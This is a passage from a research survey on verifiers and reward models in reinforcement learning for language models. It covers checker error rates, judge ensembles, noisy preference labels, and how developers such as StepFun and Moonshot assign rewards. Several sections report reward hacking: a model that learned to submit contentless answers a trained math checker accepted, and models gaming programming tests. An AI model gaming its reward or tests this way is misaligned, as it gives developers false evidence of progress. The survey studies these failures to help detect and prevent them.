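Occasional use of the perfect checker helped, but how much depended on the type of error. Using it in one step out of ten mostly eliminated the plateaus but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using it in one step out of two. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and the imperfect checker's false positive rate still rose to 1, but the models combined the trigger with correct arithmetic.

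These results are strong evidence that the overall error rate can't predict the outcome. The pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses also held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The results are weaker evidence of how often real verifiers cause a collapse, because the researchers chose the errors and used one simple task.

### An accurate checker that failed in training

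*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with real checkers for mathematics. Rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, and the share grew as the answering models became stronger. To recover these answers, the researchers sent everything the rules rejected to a second checker, a small language model.

The approach worked when the second checker was a language model that had not been trained to judge answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then trained the second checker to judge answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

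Training with the better checker produced a worse result. The model's best average on the tests was 55.6%, and its accuracy later collapsed. For about 450 training iterations, the checker's rewards closely matched the verdicts of GPT-4o, which served as a reference judge. The rewards then surged while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply, because the model had learned to submit answers that had no mathematical content but that the checker accepted as correct.

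GPT-4o is a credible reference here because its verdicts agreed closely with human judgments on ordinary answers (kappa = 0.93). The falling test scores were also independent evidence that the trained model was getting worse.

The researchers also tested checkers directly with 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answers to 471 problems. The table shows the highest acceptance rate among six representative kinds.

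| Second checker | Right answers accepted | Misleading answers accepted, worst kind | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 49% | 25.5% | No |
| The same model, trained to judge | 62% | 35.0% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without written reasoning | 78% | 1.1% | No |

Another checker did best on the fixed answers, accepting 86% of the right ones, but it also accepted 28.5% of one kind of misleading answer. A checker can therefore be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to mislead. xVerify-3B was accurate and hard to mislead, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. The untrained checker was also easy to mislead, and they suspect that it went unexploited only because the model in training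 was too weak to find the flaw.

### When several judges share an error

A developer might hope to catch such errors by using several judges, so that an answer that fools one doesn't fool the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show when this works. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. With J judges (here J is a number of judges, not Youden's index), the variance of the average error is

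Var(c) + Var(u) / J

If both variances are 0.5, the error variance is 1 for one judge, 0.625 for the average of four and 0.505 for the average of 100. Adding more judges never brings it below 0.5, because averaging can't remove the error they share. How much the judges differ depends only on u, so they can agree closely while all overrating the same answers.

Only outside evidence can reveal an error that all the judges share, as with annotators who share a bias. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, we can't tell from the scores whether it deserves an 8 or deserves a 5 but has a feature that impresses all of them.

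Optimization then finds the answers with the largest shared errors. Under their assumptions, when a developer picks the best of n answers by average score, these errors inflate that answer's score by at most √(2v log n) in expectation. Here v measures the spread of the average error, and equals its variance if errors are normally distributed. Adding judges reduces v towards its floor, but searching through more answers keeps raising the limit.

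In a test on school mathematics problems, five judges together selected the right answer more often than single judges did, by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No weighting scheme clearly beat a plain average. Selecting by average score found a right answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 candidates. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these figures may not apply to stronger models. In an earlier test, four judges provided only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab cite other work in which ensembles often reduced overoptimization, so several judges are still better than one, but agreement among judges doesn't show that an answer is good.

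### Noisy labels in a reward model

Random mistakes by annotators can turn into systematic errors once a reward model learns from them. The reward model then misscores the same answer in the same way every time, as a weak test suite does, and the language model can learn to exploit the error.

A reward model's accuracy may not reveal the damage from labeling errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy held up, to a point, when labels were randomly flipped, but the reward model's confidence in its choices fell towards 50%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it.

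The damage from label errors appears during optimization. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), gold scores fell late in training when the reward model had learned from noisy preferences, but kept improving when it had learned from clean ones. The language model trained with the noisy reward model had a win rate of 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for the one trained with the clean reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that flipping 15% of labels lowered the gold score for every training algorithm tested. Two annotators who each made random errors at that rate would agree 74.5% of the time, and many real preference datasets have lower agreement than that.

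Real label errors often follow a pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest apparent preference made the reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it. Reversing random labels would have made no difference on average, so most of these labels were probably wrong. As in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones.

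### Measurements that could give a warning

Before training, a developer can measure false positives on answers optimized against the verifier. One version of this test uses Huang and colleagues' misleading answers. It correctly identified xVerify-3B as safe and the trained checker as vulnerable, but it also flagged the untrained checker, which the model never exploited. Three checkers are too few to establish a threshold. Another version uses best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence for it, because they found a similar relationship between gold and proxy scores under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, although gold scores peaked higher under reinforcement learning. Like stand-in scores, this test can miss flaws that only training would reveal.

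Developers can also estimate conditional advantage before training, as an early warning. Egashira and colleagues did this with 9,216 answers by the untrained model. The estimate requires correct verdicts on those answers. The developer must also already suspect a particular pattern, so the method is good for ranking known weaknesses but can't find new ones.

During training, developers can re-measure the error rates on the model's latest answers. This matters because the rates can change quickly. In the arithmetic experiments, one rate climbed to almost 1 within 50 steps. The false positive rate also reached 1 in some runs that were still improving, so developers need to track the share of right answers as well. Gupta and Joshi find evidence that learned verifiers become less accurate as the model changes, but consider this only a hypothesis for checkers that compare answers with a known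 result.

The most direct evidence supports comparing the reward with a stronger judge's scores. GPT-4o's scores diverged from the reward as the exploitation began, although by then the model had already learned to exploit the checker. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of exploitation to when both the gap between the judges is large and a known shortcut has become common among high-scoring answers. The biases in its judge were planted, so a version without them was available for comparison. An ordinary developer's reference judge may share the verifier's errors, in which case no gap appears.

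Average quality can also hide a growing fault. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with visual rewards, found runs in which overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. A developer who waited for the overall score to fall would have missed this problem, so the reference judge should score important kinds of failure separately.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for an earlier signal inside the model. In programming tasks with tests that a model could game, they measured how well the model could tell whether code was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about the difference. This ability developed before sustained gaming began, and the model's score on it forecast when gaming would start and how severe it would be, even while gaming was still rare. Suppressing the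 related internal activity reduced the gaming, which suggests that the ability contributes to it. These results cover only programming tasks, so other kinds of reward need their own trials.

None of these studies tested whether low agreement between annotators predicts overoptimization. To test this directly, researchers could train reward models on several tasks with different levels of agreement, keep the amount of data and the training method the same, and record when true quality begins to fall. The closest evidence comes from artificially flipped labels. Aouad and colleagues flipped 33.6% of their labels, mostly on closely matched pairs, and peak quality still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way. Flipping labels lowers agreement in a controlled way, but it can't reproduce the mistakes that annotators share, which a model can exploit even when agreement is high.

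## Whether measured agreement predicts the result of training

Developers often choose a verifier by having several candidates judge the same answers and keeping the one that agrees most closely with a reference judge. This works only if better agreement leads to a better trained model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that researchers rarely report agreement and training gains for the same verifier.

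### Twelve verifiers on medical, legal and financial tasks

The most direct test is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026). Three of its four authors also ran the earlier coding experiments, which used artificial errors. In this study, the errors came from language models marking answers against rubrics. The researchers screened 52 models and chose 12 as verifiers, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the 8-billion-parameter model on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions. Training took more than 11,000 H100 GPU-hours.

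Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were the reference judges. On a fixed set of answers, the researchers compared each verifier's verdict on every criterion with the references' verdicts. They summarised the match as F1, which is high only if the verifier finds that an answer meets most of the criteria the reference says it meets, and few others. The same references then scored the trained models on other questions. The table shows seven of the verifiers, with the 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench scores after training.

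| Verifier | F1, hard questions | Score, hard questions | F1, mixed questions | Score, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
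| None (untrained model) | – | 0.16 | – | 0.33 |

Low agreement identified a very weak verifier. LFM2 24B had the lowest F1, and the answers of the smallest model trained with it shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. But agreement did not correctly rank the better verifiers. On the mixed questions, training with Grok 4.20 produced a better model than training with GPT-oss-20B (0.46 against 0.37), even though Grok had the lower F1.

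On the hard questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1 of 0.76, but training with Gemma 4 26B doubled the model's score, while training with Qwen3 8B halved it. Qwen3 8B also left the two smaller models below their starting scores. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why. A possible clue is that Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria during screening, even after three attempts. The agreement figures exclude such failures.

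In the published figures for the 8-billion-parameter model on mixed questions, the correlation between F1 and final score is only 0.15 across all 12 verifiers. It rises to 0.58 without Qwen3 8B, but is −0.41 among the eight remaining verifiers with an F1 of at least 0.70. With eight verifiers and one run each, that negative value could easily be chance, but the positive correlation clearly comes from the three weakest of the other 11 verifiers.

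On the financial questions, the models trained with six verifiers, whose F1s ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, all scored 0.45 or 0.46. The model trained with GPT-oss-120B, a verifier with an F1 of 0.76, scored 0.38. The share of that model's answers hitting the length limit rose from 9% to 96% during training, so its low score may be due more to length than to wrong verdicts from the verifier.

### What the cheap verifiers saved and lost

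Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-oss-20B. At those prices, grading the 96,000 answers in one training run would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma. Most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token, but Claude also used about four times as many tokens, partly because it graded one criterion at a time while the cheaper models graded up to three.

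Plesner and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a verifier. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen verifier improved on the untrained model, as a share of the improvement from the best verifier. They averaged these shares over the medical, legal and financial tasks for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Rule for choosing the verifier | Share of attainable gain | Average loss in score |
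|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 0.010 |
| Highest rank correlation with the references | 85% | 0.023 |
| Second-cheapest | 85% | 0.025 |
| Cheapest with at least 80% accuracy | 82% | 0.027 |
| Cheapest | 82% | 0.028 |
| Cheapest with an F1 of at least 0.70 | 79% | 0.033 |

The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B because it had done well in these same runs, so its 95% is probably too high an estimate for a new project. The other rows are more informative. Requiring 80% accuracy was hardly better than taking the cheapest verifier, and choosing by correlation with the references was no better than taking the second-cheapest.

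Some large losses don't show in the averages. On the mixed HealthBench questions, the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy was GPT-oss-20B. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with it achieved only 46% of the attainable gain, falling 0.062 points short. Both smaller models scored lower after training with it than before. The smallest model improved on these questions with only three of the 11 verifiers that completed a run. The paper's title therefore fits the largest model much better than the other two.

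Nobody trained a model on the references' verdicts because grading cost too much, so the experiment can't show how much a model would improve with a $133 verifier.

### Why agreement on criteria is not the training signal

F1 counts every criterion equally, but a reward weights them. GRPO then compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A verifier that makes more errors can therefore give better training signals.

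Suppose a rubric for a reply about chest pain gives 8 points for advising emergency care, 1 for naming a likely cause and 1 for plain language. A lenient verifier marks the two minor criteria as met in every reply. An erratic verifier judges those two criteria correctly, but it misses the emergency advice in reply B and credits reply C with emergency advice it doesn't contain.

| Reply | Criteria it meets | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Lenient verifier's advantage | Erratic verifier's advantage |
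|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | 1.0 | +1.21 | +1 | +1 |
| B | Emergency care only | 0.8 | +0.73 | +1 | −1 |
| C | Cause and plain language | 0.2 | −0.73 | −1 | +1 |
| D | None | 0 | −1.21 | −1 | −1 |

The lenient verifier gets four of the 12 verdicts wrong (F1 0.75), while the erratic one gets two wrong (F1 0.83). But the lenient verifier rewards both replies that advise emergency care, and the erratic one trains the model towards a reply that omits this advice.

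Normalizing rewards can also magnify a small verifier error. If eight answers deserve the same reward and the verifier wrongly credits one of them with a minor criterion, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the criterion is worth 1% of the rubric or 50%. Random errors therefore do the most damage when answers are nearly equal in quality. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses this by collecting several verdicts on each criterion, estimating its reliability and dropping unreliable criteria. Models trained this way did better on three benchmarks, including HealthBench and PRBench.

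A third difference is that agreement is measured on a fixed set of answers, while training changes the answers the model produces. In the PRBench runs, average answer length rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. A verifier that judged short answers well may judge long, truncated ones badly.

*VeriCUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer interfaces, measured agreement during training by comparing every verifier verdict in two runs with a program's check of the outcome. A trained verifier agreed with the program 81.4% of the time, and a version that relied on prompting alone agreed 77.8%.

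### How far the experiment can be trusted

The references are AI models. Two specialists in rubric data checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors. However, pairs of references agreed on only 84.4% to 90.8% of criteria in a set of 40 HealthBench tasks. Gemma 4 31B averaged 86% agreement with the references on mixed questions, which is within that range. Small differences between the best verifiers may therefore reflect which reference each one resembles rather than how accurate it is.

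The references were also used to evaluate the trained models. If a verifier and the references are all biased toward long answers, a model that learns to write longer answers will appear to have improved.

The models were small, came from one family and were trained with one algorithm. Plesner and colleagues ran no controlled repeats, so part of the gap between 0.46 and 0.37 could be due to chance. All four authors are affiliated with Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts and may benefit if developers believe that training on expert rubrics is cheap. The full tables of results, including the failed runs, make the conclusions easier to check.

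### A stronger link in mathematics

Studies of mathematics have found a closer relationship between a verifier's accuracy and the result of training. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) tested verifiers on 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one incorrect response. A model then wrote 64 solutions to each problem in two mathematics training sets. Three verifiers, with accuracies of 73%, 81% and 92%, each selected the solutions they judged correct, and the researchers trained a separate model on each selection. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on the most accurate verifier's selection did better on three mathematics tests than the one trained on the least accurate verifier's.

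This is good evidence that a 19-point difference in verifier accuracy matters, but three verifiers are too few to establish how closely the results of training follow accuracy. The experiment also used no reinforcement learning. All the solutions existed before the verifiers checked them, so the model could not learn what a verifier would wrongly accept.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning. Experts labelled 2,530 solutions to university-level problems, marking a solution as valid only if both the final answer and the reasoning were right. Five language models, whose accuracy on this set ranged from 73% to 82%, then supplied rewards for 300 training steps. Their accuracy explained 94% of the variation in final scores when the trained model had 8 billion parameters and 92% when it had 14 billion.

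Those percentages are based on five data points. The same results table includes a sixth verifier, a rule-based checker with 66% accuracy. Adding it lowers the explained variation to about 59% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger, because the smaller model did better when trained with the checker than with two of the more accurate verifiers.

To predict the result of training well, an agreement figure should also cover the same judgment that the reward will use. The rewards in this experiment required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. The verifiers' accuracy at judging only the final answers explains just 55% or so of the variation for the smaller model and about 44% for the larger.

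### Accuracy and spread in reward models

For a reward model, accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward variance matters too. This is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one language model's answers to the same prompt. If one reward model scores four answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.503, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.497, both models rank the answers identically. But training with the second changes the language model very little at each step, because the size of each update depends on the differences between scores.

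Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise quality by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large.

The experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong reward model's scores as the truth. It compared six other reward models. Five differed in their training data, and the sixth ranked every pair correctly but had its scores compressed into a narrow range. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the sixth reward model, which was designed to be accurate but to improve the language model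 slowly, so it shows that accuracy isn't enough on its own rather than that accuracy is harmful.

Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in this experiment does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. That division would undo a uniform shrinking of the scores, so low variance should hinder training less under GRPO, unless every answer gets the same score.

The best reward model also differed from one language model to another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in practice. In its benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four or, on some questions, score every valid answer above every invalid one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16 sampling, which closely resembles the benchmark because both involve picking from a fixed set of answers.

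The relationship was weaker in reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had been built from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results.

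### Range, type of error and length of training

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from how widely their verifiers varied in quality. Agreement predicts training results well when some verifiers are poor, as in *VerifyBench*, and badly when all of them are fairly good. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three capable judges and found that they trained comparable models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, training with each of five judges on the same rubrics raised a model's HealthBench score from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

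No single level of accuracy makes a verifier good enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracies of 81% or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. But Wang and colleagues compared five verifiers with accuracies of about 82% or less, and each at least doubled the smaller model's average score of 17%. Their test kept only solutions that were hard to judge, which lowers accuracy. Similarly, Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% on the standard set of *VerifyBench* and 71.8% on a harder one. On the harder set, it scored slightly lower than Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, so even the ranking of two verifiers can depend on the test.

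The type of error explains other exceptions. An agreement figure gives equal weight to errors that normalization cancels, random errors that mostly slow learning, and errors that a model can learn to exploit. This could explain why two verifiers with an F1 of 0.76 had opposite effects, although nobody has shown which errors were responsible. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained a better model than one with 8 billion. The paper selected its judge by the results of training, not by accuracy alone.

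Short training runs can also make a verifier look better than it is. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, while Huang and colleagues' model took about 450 iterations to start exploiting its mathematics checker. Steps differ in size between studies, but a cheap verifier that looks good after 100 steps could still fail later. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide a late decline.

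Which reward model works best can depend on how long training lasts. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on a less accurate reward model raised true quality faster than training on the true reward during the first couple of passes through the data, but its gains levelled off sooner as training continued.

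## Choosing between rule-based checkers and reward models for each prompt

A general-purpose model trains on many kinds of prompt, and no single verifier suits them all. For every prompt in the training set, the developer has to decide what will score the answers. Published systems mostly follow the same steps:

1. Label the prompt by subject, usually by noting which dataset it came from.
2. Attach a verifier and whatever it needs, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a rubric.
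3. Sample several answers from the model and score them.
4. Convert the scores to a common scale, often from 0 to 1.
5. Combine prompts from different subjects in chosen proportions and update the model.

### How StepFun assigns rewards

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer StepFun used verifiable rewards to train a model it released in February 2026. When preparing the prompts, StepFun first removed any with images, external links or open-ended requirements that have no unique final answer. Rule-based programs then scored answers to logic, code and instruction-following prompts. For science and mathematics, an open model called gpt-oss-120b compared each answer with a reference answer.

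Open-ended prompts go to a pairwise reward model, which reasons about whether the new answer beats a fixed reference response and gives a confidence score. StepFun converts this into a win rate using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores d into a probability of winning:

win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

An answer that ties with the reference (d = 0) earns 0.5, and one that is ahead by 1 earns 0.73. A penalty for excessive length lowers the confidence score, so an overlong answer could drop from 0.73 to 0.5. Answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language earn zero, regardless of the reward model's score.

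StepFun tested two of these choices on an internal model. Over 450 training steps, checking science and mathematics answers with a model gave results 2.0% better on average than checking them with math-verify, a rule-based program that compares mathematical expressions. Over 200 steps, penalizing the pairwise reward model for reaching the right preference through faulty reasoning improved results on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

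Some of the 2.0% gain may come from a stricter grading standard rather than from recognizing correct answers in unusual forms. StepFun's grading instructions also require the model to check each reasoning step and reject incomplete or repetitive responses, and math-verify does neither.

The benefit should also depend on the form of the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based checkers, and suggests that either kind works on DeepScaleR, a training set where many answers are numbers from mathematics competitions. A program can easily compare two numbers, but equivalent formulas can look very different.

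### Other developers' systems

Tulu 3 used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and DeepSeek-R1 added preference-based rewards near the end of training. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), these preference-based rewards were meant to improve the model's language skills.

Newer systems cover more subjects and often use both kinds of reward in the same run. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most complete public account. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describe models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

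| System | Where rules decide | Where a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Mathematics, code, precise instructions | Chat, with a reference answer if one exists |
| *Kimi K2* | Code, instructions about length or style | Nuanced instructions, faithfulness to sources, creative writing, open-ended questions |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Reasoning and agent tasks, many image tasks | General tasks, visual puzzles, and finer aspects of quality on tasks that rules also check |
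| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, code, instruction following | Science and mathematics, search, research reports, open-ended prompts |

All four use rules for code and a model for open-ended writing. They differ on mathematics, for which Olmo 3 uses a program and StepFun uses a model. Kimi's announcement of K2 makes the same basic distinction, giving mathematics and competition coding as typical verifiable tasks and a research report as a non-verifiable one.

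For subjective prompts, Kimi K2 acts as its own judge by comparing its answers in pairs against several rubrics. Moonshot keeps updating this judge during training, using answers to prompts that have verifiable rewards. Moonshot hopes that training the judge to recognize correct solutions also improves its judgment of essays. The Kimi K2 report doesn't isolate the effect of this step, and skill at spotting algebra mistakes may not carry over to prose.

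A developer can also avoid the choice by training only on prompts that a program can check. *K2-Think* (2025), which describes an unrelated model despite the similar name, used about 92,000 such prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. This suits a reasoning model, but it doesn't directly reward good writing.

### Assigning by dataset or by classifier

The simplest method is to use the same verifier for every prompt in a dataset. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact matching for HotPotQA, math-verify for three mathematics sets, test cases for MBPP and a small language model for five sets of questions, including the multiple-choice GPQA. The small model receives the reference answer and outputs yes or no. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) divides subjects further, using exact matching for mathematics,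 logic and science problems with one definite answer and a trained model for those whose answers can take several forms.

Choosing one verifier for a whole dataset takes almost no effort, but a dataset can contain very different prompts. Even a single prompt can need two verifiers. For example, "Explain inflation to a child in under 100 words" needs a rule-based checker to count the words and a reward model to judge whether the explanation is clear enough for a child.

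A classifier can split such a prompt into parts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), a language model writes a short program for each constraint that code can check, and a yes-or-no question for a judge to answer for each of the other constraints. *Kimi K2* divides instructions the same way and adds a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

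*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to rubrics. For some criteria, the judge compares the response with a known answer and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. For others, the judge is instructed to find the relevant value in the response and pass it to a scoring tool without judging whether it is correct. Finding a value is usually easier than grading it, but a misread value still produces a wrong score.

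### Trying rules first

A cascade runs a cheap rule-based checker on every answer and sends only the rejected ones to a model. This saves money and can recover right answers written in unusual forms, but it also gives every wrong answer the checker rejects another chance to be accepted.

Suppose the rules accept a share a of right answers and no wrong ones, and the model accepts a share b of the right answers it sees and a share f of the wrong ones. Then the cascade accepts

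right answers: a + (1 − a)b
wrong answers: f

Gupta and Joshi's error rates for a rule-based checker and a language model on MATH-500 show how a cascade, in which the model checks the answers that the rules reject, could do worse than the rules alone. If the model's error rates were the same on those rejected answers as overall, the cascade would accept 98.3% of right answers but also 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's J would fall from 0.90 with rules alone to 0.65. The cascade would improve J only if the model accepted fewer than about 8.7% of wrong answers, because the rules reject so few right answers.

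A cascade also lets the answer influence which verifier judges it. If the rules can't parse an answer, it goes to the model-based verifier, so a language model in training can learn to write answers that reach the weaker verifier. Assigning verifiers by prompt removes this influence. Huang and colleagues' mathematics checker, which the trained model learned to exploit, was the second stage of a cascade.

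Rule-based checkers can also contain small cascades. The mathematics checker in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) extracts the boxed answer or, if there is none, the last number in the response. It then tests for up to five seconds whether the answer is algebraically equivalent to the reference. If this test times out, the checker compares the two as text, so a correct formula that takes too long to simplify gets a much stricter test than one that simplifies quickly.

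### Combining two scores

Rules can check only part of some tasks. A working program may be unreadable, for example. For these tasks, *Kimi K2.5* uses reward models in addition to verified rewards to capture qualities such as the right level of detail and the look of generated documents. It uses several alternative rubrics to make the scores harder to exploit.

The formula for combining the scores matters. Suppose answer A is correct and answer B is wrong, but a judge gives A 0.4 for style and B 0.9.

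| Formula | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 or 1) plus style on a scale of 0 to 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Average, with both on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Correctness multiplied by style | 0.4 | 0 |

The first formula trains the model to write stylish wrong answers simply because of the units. Averaging fixes that. The wrong answer would then beat a correct one only if the correct one's style score were below −0.1, which can't happen in this case, but some correct answers would lose if style had more weight. Multiplying guarantees that a wrong answer earns nothing. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recommends making the reward depend on correctness like this once a model starts to exploit a reward with several components. However, if every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model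 learns nothing from that prompt.

### A strict matcher on a question with many answers

Using a rule-based checker on a prompt that needs a reward model does a different kind of damage from the reverse mistake. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the first n whole numbers, and the reference answer is n(n + 1)/2. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives n²/2 + n/2 as an example of an equivalent form that a grader must accept. Suppose also that, out of ten answers, two match the reference text, four use the equivalent form and four are wrong.

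A text matcher rewards only the first two. Under GRPO, those two get an advantage of +2, and the other eight, including the four in the equivalent form, get −0.5. The model still learns to answer correctly, because the matcher never rewards a mistake, but it learns more slowly and picks up a pointless preference for one notation.

The damage is greater when the valid answers are really different. If the prompt is "Give a whole number whose square is greater than 50" and the answer key lists only 8, a model that answers 9, 10, 11 and 12 gets zero reward for all four and learns nothing. If it sometimes answers 8, it will learn to give only that answer.

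Neither case requires a reward model. An algebra program can check the first answer, and a program can check the second by squaring the number and comparing it with 50. A developer should ask whether a program could test a property of the answer, instead of matching it to a key, before concluding that a prompt needs a model to judge it. Many image tasks in *Kimi K2.5* work this way. For instance, when the model outlines an object, the reward is the overlap between its outline and the correct one, so slightly different outlines can both score well.

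### A reward model on a question with one answer

Using a reward model where a rule-based checker would work can teach a model to give wrong answers. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. A reward model that doesn't see the correct answer scores four responses by how convincing they look, so it could give a wrong one the highest score.

| Response | Matcher's reward | Matcher's advantage | Reward model's score | Reward model's advantage |
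|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, brief working | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 408, brief working | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 418, clear and detailed working | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | +1.41 |
| 398, no working | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.41 |

The matcher rewards both correct responses. The reward model reinforces neither of them and strongly reinforces the polished wrong one. A text matcher that rejects valid answers mostly wastes training, but a reward model that scores convincing mistakes above correct answers can train a model to make such mistakes.

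Much of this risk comes from withholding the correct answer from the judge rather than from using a model. StepFun gives its model for checking mathematics a reference answer, and *Olmo 3* gives its chat judge one whenever it exists. A judge with the reference doesn't have to work out the answer itself, but it can still make mistakes, and a model trained against it may still learn to exploit them.

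### Unequal reward scales

Two rewards with the same range, 0 to 1, can influence training very differently. Suppose a model gets two of its four answers to a mathematics prompt right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. On a chat prompt, a judge scores four answers 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The table gives the average absolute value of the advantages.

| How the algorithm calculates advantages | Mathematics prompt | Chat prompt |
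|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | 1 | 0.89 |

Without the division, the mathematics prompt has ten times as much influence as the chat prompt. The division makes their influence nearly equal, even if the judge's scores differ only by chance.

*Olmo 3* and *Kimi K2* both leave out the division by the rewards' standard deviation. Olmo 3's developers did so because dividing inflates the advantages on prompts that are too easy or too hard, where the rewards barely vary. Without the division, chat scores count for less whenever the judge's scores are close together, so using equal numbers of prompts from each subject doesn't give the subjects equal influence.

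Win rates against a fixed reference have a related problem, because they distinguish less clearly between answers as the model improves. When the model is about as good as the reference, increasing an answer's score by 1 raises its win rate from 0.50 to 0.73. Once the model is far better, the same increase might raise it only from 0.95 to 0.98. The developer may therefore need to replace the reference with a stronger one as training proceeds.

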